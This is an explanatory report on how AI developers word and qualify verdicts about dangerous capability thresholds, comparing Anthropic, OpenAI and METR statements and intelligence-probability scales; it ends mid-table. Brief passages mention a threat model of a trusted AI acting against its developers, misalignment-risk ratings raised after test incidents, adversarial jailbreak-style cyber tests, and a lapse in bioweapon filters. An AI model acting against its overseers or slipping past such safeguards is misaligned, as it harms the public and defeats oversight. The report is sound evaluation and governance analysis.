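# Communicating Confidence in Verdicts on AI Capability Thresholds

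## Capability thresholds, verdicts and the people who act on them

AI developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Many also publish capability thresholds in advance. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's existing precautions would no longer be enough, so a model that reaches it requires stronger safeguards or some other action. The developer usually sets the threshold, but sometimes a regulator does. A verdict, which developers often call a determination, is the stated judgement that a particular model does or does not cross a threshold. The tests rarely settle whether it does, but executives still have to decide whether to release the model. Outsiders, who mostly cannot run the tests themselves, have to decide how far to believe what the developer has written.

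In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea that developers should publish safety policies for their strongest models. By December 2025 twelve developers had done so, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical", while Google DeepMind uses the term "Critical Capability Levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

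### Weapons and automated research

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines them in full, and the company's test reports use the short names CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with catastrophic effect. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It assumes a much stronger user, such as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but without any of the few hundred or so specialists in the world who could see the project through. A model crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for that specialist from the design of the agent to its release. A model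 with extensive knowledge of virology can therefore still fall short of CB-2.

The third threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic worries about AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now it assesses only research on AI itself. A model meets the threshold if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to steepen further.

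By "twice as fast", Anthropic means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, it multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, and a year at twice the pace multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because twice the input may not bring twice the progress.

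### What goes into a verdict

Evidence that is quicker to gather tends to be weaker. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that automated tests run quickly but often give only partial insight, while studies with human experts take longer and bear more directly on real-world risk.

Both kinds appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety judgements. In automated tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable ability. It scored 0.58 on a virology exam with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. In a test with unpublished RNA data, it was better at predicting how sequences would perform than 90 percent of the 57 people who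 had tried the same task.

Expert red teaming, in which specialists try to use a model as an attacker would and then rate how much it helped, suggested less capability. Anthropic's biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. This mattered a lot for CB-2, since that threshold is about replacing such a specialist.

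An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran on an earlier model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

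For automated research, a developer can also study its own staff. In April 2026 Anthropic asked its technical employees how much more productive an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them. The average answer was about fourfold, but Anthropic estimated that the model sped up its overall progress less than twofold, and METR suspected that the employees had overestimated. For Mythos 5.1, the most important evidence was that staff had used it extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them.

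Outside testers provide a check on developers' verdicts. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, received benchmark scores from Anthropic and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. It concluded that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold, so its finding was evidence for Anthropic's verdict rather than a separate verdict.

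Weaker models get less testing. In a summary for the general public, Anthropic (2026) said it had used only automated tests to check Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, for chemical and biological risks. Stronger models had not crossed CB-2, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 had not either. This is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake in the verdict on the stronger models carries over to the verdict on the smaller one.

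### From test to report

The chain has four steps: test results, a judgement about the capability, a decision about safeguards or release, and a published report.

Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 in-house, on several versions of the model, including one not trained to refuse harmful requests. A refusal can look like inability, so removing refusals is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep the people who assess a model suitably separate from the people who build it.

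Next, the company's specialists weigh the results against the wording of the threshold, which they do by judgement rather than by formula. Mythos 5.1 passed a preset mark on both of Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2, but Anthropic still concluded that the model does not cross CB-2. It regards those tests as necessary but insufficient, and the red teamers had found weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. Under the rules for Anthropic's periodic risk reports, in-house experts draft the assessment and colleagues look for flaws in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

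The same two people decide what to do about the verdict, which is a separate question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows established standards in distinguishing risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk is acceptable. A developer may add protections even when a model hasn't been shown to cross a threshold. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 but still restricted access to its more sensitive biology skills. It also treats its recent models as if they cross CB-1 without being certain that they do, a practice known as precautionary classification. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay about an earlier pair of Claude models, observes that developers make many protective decisions before a model has clearly crossed any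 threshold. A developer may also sell a model that does cross a threshold, if it believes that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is low enough.

Finally, the developer publishes a system card with each model. A risk report periodically assesses the risk from all of a developer's models together, and Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was its first. The next, in August, covered the company's models and actions up to 15 July. The public gets a redacted version, while at least 200 employees see the full text.

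Every step before a verdict is published adds uncertainty. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps to build a real weapon, so the tests use substitute tasks, and Anthropic doubts that scores on one of its DNA-design tests are strong evidence about working biology. Tests may also fail to elicit a model's full capability. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The thresholds use imprecise words like "significantly", and Anthropic has revised its definition for automated research twice since February 2026, saying in July that it had proven hard to define precisely. Samples are small, as with the three chemists. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached an earlier version of the automated-research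 threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Who reads a verdict, and what they decide

A company's board can use a verdict to approve a release, delay it or challenge the executives who want it, but how much of this it does depends on the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve a risk report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They need explicit approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. The trust can also ask for an outside review.

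A regulator has to decide whether the developer has complied with the law and its own published policy, and whether to intervene. The verdict alone is of little use in judging compliance, because a developer could follow its procedures faithfully and still reach a wrong verdict, or reach a right one carelessly. The regulator needs to see which definition the developer applied and how it reasoned from the evidence to its conclusion.

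Outside experts judge whether the reasoning is sound, and other readers rely on their judgment. METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, one of the text as it had received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers still did not think that the report adequately supported this conclusion. They had seen non-public material that most outsiders have not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* assessed the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 from public evidence alone and pointed out how much the verdict depended on evaluations by people, which an outsider would find hard to repeat.

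The public and the press decide whether to trust the developer, often based on one line. When the August 2026 risk report came out, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an unreleased model and Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned AI, which had gone from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* said that most coverage had done much the same and had missed a more serious disclosure further into the report, that for eleven months filters against help with biological weapons had not run on a large body of contractors' conversations. Because a rating makes an easy headline, the people who write the rating should expect many readers to see nothing else.

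### Likelihood and confidence

All of these readers need to know the verdict's likelihood, meaning how probable it is that the verdict is true, and the confidence it deserves, meaning how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. Suppose two people each put the chance that the 8:05 train will be late at 30 percent. One has caught it every working day for two years and kept count. The other moved to town yesterday and is guessing from trains elsewhere. They state the same likelihood, but the commuter is entitled to more confidence. A week of late trains should hardly change the commuter's estimate, but it might well double the newcomer's.

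METR's objection to the February report was about confidence. A conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is too thin.

In its August report, Anthropic stated its doubt about one risk rating alongside the rating and factored its doubt about another into the rating itself. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, it rated the risk from automated research as low and added that it was less confident of this than in earlier reports, partly because models had outgrown its most concrete tests. It raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Readers who see only the two "low" ratings can't tell that Anthropic accounted for doubt differently in each.

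## Deciding which claim the report makes

A likelihood has to be the likelihood of something, so whoever writes a verdict must first settle what it asserts. Reports on capability thresholds make five different claims, sometimes within a single paragraph:

- the model crosses the threshold;
- the model does not cross it;
- the developer cannot rule out that the model crosses it;
- the developer treats the model as if it crosses it;
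- the residual risk is low, whatever the model can do.

Doctors make the same distinctions. A doctor might tell a patient that he has measles, that he doesn't, that the tests so far can't rule it out, that the hospital will isolate him as though he had it, or that the other patients on the ward are safe because they have all had the vaccine. The first two statements are about the patient, the third is about the tests, the fourth is about what the hospital will do, and the fifth is mostly about other people's vaccinations. If the hospital isolates him as a precaution and he later tells his family that he had measles, he may well be wrong, even though the doctor told him nothing false.

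### The model crosses the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

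On 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra, its next model, was the first it had placed at that threshold. The claim would be false if Astra could do neither of the two things in the threshold's definition.

Ability is easier to prove than inability because one success is enough to show it. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test's contents had leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws revealed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands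 on the host computer, and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

These results leave little doubt about what Astra can do to a browser and an operating system. But the definition requires "many" critical systems, and going from a few to many takes judgement, so "We now believe" is fair wording. At the release two days later, OpenAI dropped "believe". Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the model "meets our Critical threshold", and the system card (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's first model "to reach the Critical level". The evidence was strong enough that this does little harm, but someone who reads only the later documents would not learn that judgement was involved.

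A reader may infer from a claim of this kind that the ability exists and that the developer's policy now requires the developer to do more. OpenAI, for example, requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level during development as well as before release. The claim doesn't show whether those safeguards are good enough.

### The model does not cross the threshold

A negative verdict is false if anyone with the skills and resources that the threshold assumes could get the model to do the dangerous thing, so the tester has to worry about every prompt and tool that the tests left out. Anthropic used to rely on what it called rule-out evaluations, tasks so basic to the dangerous ability that a model that failed them was very unlikely to have it. This approach works well while models fail the tasks, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview no longer failed the ones for automated research. Anthropic wrote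 in the model's system card that these tasks no longer provided evidence that the model fell short. It also announced there that it would put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out", partly because its new policy calls for an overall assessment of risk.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the automated-research threshold, but added: "We hold this with less confidence than for any prior model." One reason for doubt was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It showed Anthropic's models improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the start of the change. The threshold applies only to a doubling caused by AI, so Anthropic had to argue that AI had not caused this speedup. It interviewed the researchers behind the gains, who said they had made them without much help from AI. It also pointed out that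 the index measured the work of earlier models, and that Mythos Preview's supposed major discoveries turned out to be smaller than first reported when colleagues looked into them. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

"Less confidence than for any prior model" is an honest comparison, but readers can't tell from it how much confidence remains. It would be true whether confidence had fallen from near-certainty to slightly below it or from moderate to poor.

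A negative verdict can also depend on how one reads the threshold. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams to make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that "under a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, simply by making people more productive. But it had meant the threshold to mark a large change, like the one constant access to a world-leading expert would bring, and on that reading the model fell short. Anthropic has since rewritten the definition. The verdict arguably held only under the intended reading, which readers could not have seen if Anthropic had not printed its interpretation next to its conclusion.

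By June the doubt was about the model rather than the wording. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence for crossing came from an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI models. Each team planned how to protect rice from an engineered fungus, a harmless counterpart to weapons work. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that the graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

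The model rarely came up with anything new and had poor strategic judgement, which counted against its having crossed the threshold. It sometimes went ahead with plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic put the model "near the border" of the threshold and thought it might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

The verdict that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 means only that the model cannot replace the rare specialist across the whole job. It could still be useful to weapon-makers. In the same document, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

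The wording became firmer in September, when Anthropic wrote that it had "determined" that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, a judgement it held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic found the newer model modestly more capable than Mythos 5, although the firmer wording could suggest that it was further from the threshold. In a repeat of the rice exercise, the specialist teams did slightly better than the generalists this time, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Red teamers did report two more weaknesses. The model sometimes misstated what published studies had found, and it wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

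Much of the argument depends on those weaknesses, so one of Anthropic's caveats is important. The red teamers worked with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version than in the released model. If so, the testing was biased towards a negative verdict. Anthropic wrote that this modestly reduced its confidence.

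### The developer cannot rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. These safeguards met AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic at the time required for any model that crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed that threshold, and explained that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks".

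This is a claim about Anthropic's evidence. It would be true even if Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, as long as the tests had not shown that to whatever standard Anthropic required. The less testing a developer does, the more it cannot rule out, and a company that ran no tests at all could truthfully say that it cannot rule out any of its thresholds.

A reader may infer that the developer does not consider the chance of crossing the threshold negligible, but can't tell from the phrase how large the chance is. A developer could use it whether they thought the chance was 5 percent or 90 percent.

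The phrase matters because of where policies put the burden of proof. When Anthropic switched on the new protections, it explained that its policy required the higher level if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it, so doubt alone could be enough. Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level up, and concluded that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, did not need ASL-3.

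OpenAI used nearly the same words about Astra on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports preliminary results strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", a conclusion the company had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies to test it.

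Twenty-five days later OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. At Anthropic the equivalent doubt persisted, and sixteen months after Opus 4 the company still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1. "Cannot rule out" can thus describe doubt that lasts a few weeks while tests finish or doubt that is more or less permanent. A developer that uses the phrase should say which it means, what result would settle the question and when that result is due.

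Some findings support only an even weaker claim. On a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, the version without refusal training scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. But the test looked too easy for current models and measured effects on simulated people. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive".

### The developer treats the model as crossing

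Precautionary classification usually follows from "cannot rule out", and reports often present the two together. Anthropic described the stronger safeguards on Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action". Because the classification is a decision about conduct, a failure to apply the safeguards would make it false, but no discovery about the model could. The lapse in filtering that The Next Web reported therefore bears more directly on Anthropic's precautionary claims than any test score does.

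OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. A model is High in this area if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that "we do not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could, but that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". This is about as clear as such a statement gets, because readers learn both what OpenAI did and that it had not established whether the model had the capability.

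A year later, the explanation was shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens by stating that the company is "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" in both cybersecurity and biology. The next sentence states that none of the three reach the High threshold in AI self-improvement. Only the verbs show that the first statement is a decision and the second is a finding.

The distinction between treating a model as High and finding that it is High is easily lost when a verdict is repeated. In July OpenAI was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. In August, its post on Astra said that earlier models including Sol had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold", but gave no new evidence about Sol. Similarly, the summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card says the model has CB-1 capabilities, while the body only treats it as having them. These changes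 may have been unintentional, since "treated as High" is awkward to repeat and "High" is shorter.

A precautionary classification is weak evidence that the danger is real. Safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, so a developer that applies them probably thinks the danger is real, but developers can also come to apply the classification out of habit. Anthropic wrote that it would class Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary, in part because the model was stronger than earlier ones for which it had not ruled CB-1 out. That default is reasonable, but it means the label would have been the same across a wide range of test results.

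A developer can also take a more limited precaution. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but still gave Fable 5, the public version of the same model, new filters that restrict advanced biological research. In September it kept these safeguards for Mythos 5.1 and described them as "conservatively expanded" compared with those on weaker models such as Opus 5. Anthropic does not treat either model as crossing CB-2, but it acts on the possibility that its verdict is wrong or that a model just below the threshold is also dangerous.

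### The residual risk is low

A claim about residual risk covers the model together with its safeguards and the people who might attack them. It can be false even if the capability verdict is correct. OpenAI made such a claim about Astra in the same announcement as the Critical verdict, saying it believed the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither this claim nor the evidence for it bears on whether Astra is Critical. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and monitoring around the model were meant to catch the other 8.5 percent.

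For Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". Much of the uncertainty was about factors outside the model. Anthropic thought a well-resourced state that tried hard could have a significant chance of obtaining the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing it. It did not believe states were prioritizing this, but if one began to, the rating could quickly become wrong even if the model stayed the same.

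A "low" risk rating can depend on safeguards or on the model's limited capability. In April Anthropic wrote that the risk from novel weapons would remain low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone, because the model was not capable enough to matter much. That rating depends on the capability verdict. The rating for known weapons relied on filters, access controls and protection against theft, so it could stay low even if the model were found to cross CB-1. A report that gives both ratings as "low" should say what each one depends on.

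The most striking case of high capability and low risk involves a threshold that gets little attention. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can access sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to cause a disaster by acting against their developers' wishes. Anthropic wrote that this threat model is "applicable" to Mythos 5, meaning that the model is capable and trusted enough for the danger to arise. But Anthropic rated the risk as very low, mainly because it found no sign that the model had harmful goals of its own. "Applicable" is a poor word for that level of capability and trust, because a reader could take it to mean that the topic is relevant or that the danger is present.

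### How outside testers word their findings

Outside testers face the same choice of claim, usually with less time and access. The claims they can support depend on which way their tests can be wrong. A finding that the model's capability is at least a given level (a lower bound) can help show that it crosses a threshold, but only a finding that its capability is no higher than a given level (an upper bound) can help show that it does not.

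Outside researchers gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with no published solution. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found two. The researchers were short of time, and Anthropic reported their results as a lower bound. Mythos Preview might have found the fifth insight with more time, so its failure to do so is weak evidence of a limit.

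METR tried to find an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities by running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR wrote that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" of the model with these tasks. It still concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and added that a more confident assessment would need more evidence of every kind. Anthropic accurately described the finding as consistent with its own, but the two agree partly because METR used information from Anthropic.

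METR's statement on Mythos 5.1 is a good model of graded wording. METR says the model is "likely" more capable than public ones. They "currently suspect" that the model's skills are not enough for full automation or a drastic speed-up, and they "tentatively think" that much research happens with slower and costlier feedback than tests provide. In a footnote, which Anthropic printed with the rest, METR disclosed that a source they could not name had also made them more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers cannot check that source, but they know that part of the conclusion rests on it. METR did not indicate how much more confidence "likely" expresses than "suspect".

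### Does precaution make the verdict unimportant?

One could argue that these distinctions don't matter once the safeguards are in place. A threshold exists to trigger safeguards, so if the developer has already applied them, finding out whether the model really crosses it will change nothing, and the experts would do better to spend their time trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. Where it has put adequate protections in place for a model that crosses a threshold, it may analyse the crossing itself in less detail because the question is then, in its words, "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk".

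This seems right for the choice of CB-1 safeguards. Another trial with a dozen more biologists would be expensive, and it is hard to imagine a result that would persuade Anthropic to switch the filters off.

But readers also use verdicts to judge how close the next threshold is, and a precautionary label hides that distance. Anthropic has given its strongest models the same precautionary treatment for known weapons since Opus 4. In May 2025 it could rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of safeguards. In June 2026 it put Mythos 5 near the border of CB-2. Anyone who followed only the label for known weapons would have seen no change in those thirteen months. The same problem can arise within a single release. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave a flagship model and two cheaper, less capable ones the same label, High.

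Residual risk also depends on capability. If one attacker in a thousand gets past the filters, the severity depends on what the model can help that attacker do, which a developer that has stopped measuring capability cannot judge. A provisional precaution needs a verdict too, or it can never end. When Anthropic raised the safeguards on Opus 4, it wrote that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

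Precautions also disrupt a developer's work more at higher thresholds. Treating a model as High or as CB-1 mostly means running filters that the developer has already built. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it had to pause work, and later reported delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. No company will do that for every model indefinitely, so getting the verdict right matters a great deal at the higher thresholds.

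The argument therefore works as advice about where to spend effort on one set of safeguards, but not about what to publish. A report that includes a sentence such as "we treat the model as CB-1" also needs to give the model's distance from CB-2 and the evidence for it. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5, explaining its reasoning on CB-2 in more detail than before because the risk was higher than for any earlier model.

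### Intermediate warning levels

The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that developers make many of their protective decisions before a model has clearly crossed any threshold. Developers could therefore set an intermediate warning level in advance, below the threshold, with its own test and consequences. They could then report that a model has passed the warning level for CB-2 but not CB-2 itself, which is more informative than "does not cross" and easier to compare between models than "much less clear".

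Google DeepMind already sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, to flag that a model might reach a level before the next round of tests. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cybersecurity level but not the level itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have in effect improvised warning levels. Anthropic's extra filters on Fable 5 were a response to a model near the threshold, and OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement triggered a list of actions well before the verdict on Astra.

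The warning level is hard to set. A low one soon stops distinguishing between models, as happened with Anthropic's automated research tasks. Relying on a single kind of test is also risky. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said in advance that it would consider CB-2 capability plausible if at least a third of the expert red teamers, and no fewer than three, gave the model the top rating of 4. No expert has yet given any of its models a 4. If that had been the only warning level, Mythos 5 would not have reached it, even though the rice exercise suggested that generalists using the model could match specialists. A warning level that any one of several tests could trigger would have caught this, but it would also cause more false alarms.

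Adding a warning level seems worthwhile for thresholds that are burdensome to act on. A false alarm at that level leads to only some extra testing and a few filters. Without a warning level, the developer has to reduce everything it knows about a borderline model to "crosses" or "does not cross". However, the extra line does give people another thing to argue about, and words like "significantly" would be no more precise there than they are in the main threshold.

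### The wording side by side

The phrases below are in date order. All are the developers' own words except the entry for Gemini, which is a paraphrase.

| Developer and model | Phrase | Claim type | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Cannot rule out | Crossing "not yet determined" |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | "precautionary, provisional action" | Treated as crossing | Safeguards may change after more testing |
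| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Alert threshold reached, capability level not reached | Does not cross, with a warning | Conveyed by the alert |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | "decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability" | Treated as crossing | No "definitive evidence" |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "does not cross the automated AI-R&D capability threshold" | Does not cross | Less confidence than for any earlier model |
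| Anthropic, Mythos 5, June 2026 | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Does not cross | "much less clear and obvious" than before |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, June 2026 | "low, but higher than for any previous model" | Residual risk is low | "significant uncertainty" |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" | Treated as crossing | None beside the phrase |
| OpenAI, Astra, 7 August 2026 | "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" | Cannot rule out | Evaluations "preliminary" |
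| OpenAI, Astra, 1 September 2026 | "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Crosses | "We now believe" |
| OpenAI, Astra, 1 September 2026 | "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | Residual risk is low | "we believe" |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Does not cross | "some uncertainty" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | "meets our Critical threshold" | Crosses | None beside the phrase |

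## Stating how likely it is that the model crosses the threshold

Readers of a verdict will want to know how likely it is to be true. METR wrote that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to automate long frontier research projects. Most people would take that to mean a chance of more than half, but they can't tell whether METR thought its chance of being wrong was one in three or one in fifty. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts deal with this by publishing tables that give each word a range of probabilities, but the ranges differ between the two fields.

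### Where the tables came from

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had worked on the text. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls a State Department official asking him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was jolted because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and found that their odds ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

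Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned odds to phrases. Their first version had eleven phrases, but they concluded that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. The second had five: "almost certain" (93 percent, give or take 6), "probable" (75, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on an official vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that appeared alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

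The table caught on anyway, especially in the military. Lewis (2008), in *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, points out that a chart in a 1974 defence estimate on China would work quite well for interpreting the 2007 US estimate on Iran's nuclear programme.

*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) went further and tried numbers. From January 1976, the agency's analysts put percentages on judgements in some of their reports, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The agency then sent a survey to 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgement in one of its main series. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer.

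Marchio has not found a definitive reason why it ended. The officials who had pushed for it left, including the deputy secretary of defense in January 1977 and the agency's director seven months later. Few readers seem to have tried to keep it. A study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found in April 1977 that the experiments had attracted little enthusiasm. This is probably better evidence of demand than a survey that five out of six recipients ignored. Some analysts also worried that percentages made their hunches look more precise than they were. A former DIA analyst blamed poor training and the agency's failure to consistently track whether its judgements had come true. An AI developer could easily repeat that last mistake, and then nobody would learn whether its "70 percent" verdicts are right about 70 percent of the time.

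The terrorist attacks of 2001 and the failure to assess Iraq's weapons correctly revived the subject. US intelligence estimates began to carry a box that explained their terms, and in January 2015 the Director of National Intelligence signed a new version of Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from two equivalent sets of seven terms. (ODNI is the director's office.)

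### Three scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has its own scale. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set it out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010), which the IPCC also used for its sixth assessment. British analysts use a third scale, the "probability yardstick", which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. UK Defence Intelligence has used it in its public updates on the war in Ukraine.

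| IPCC | US Directive 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
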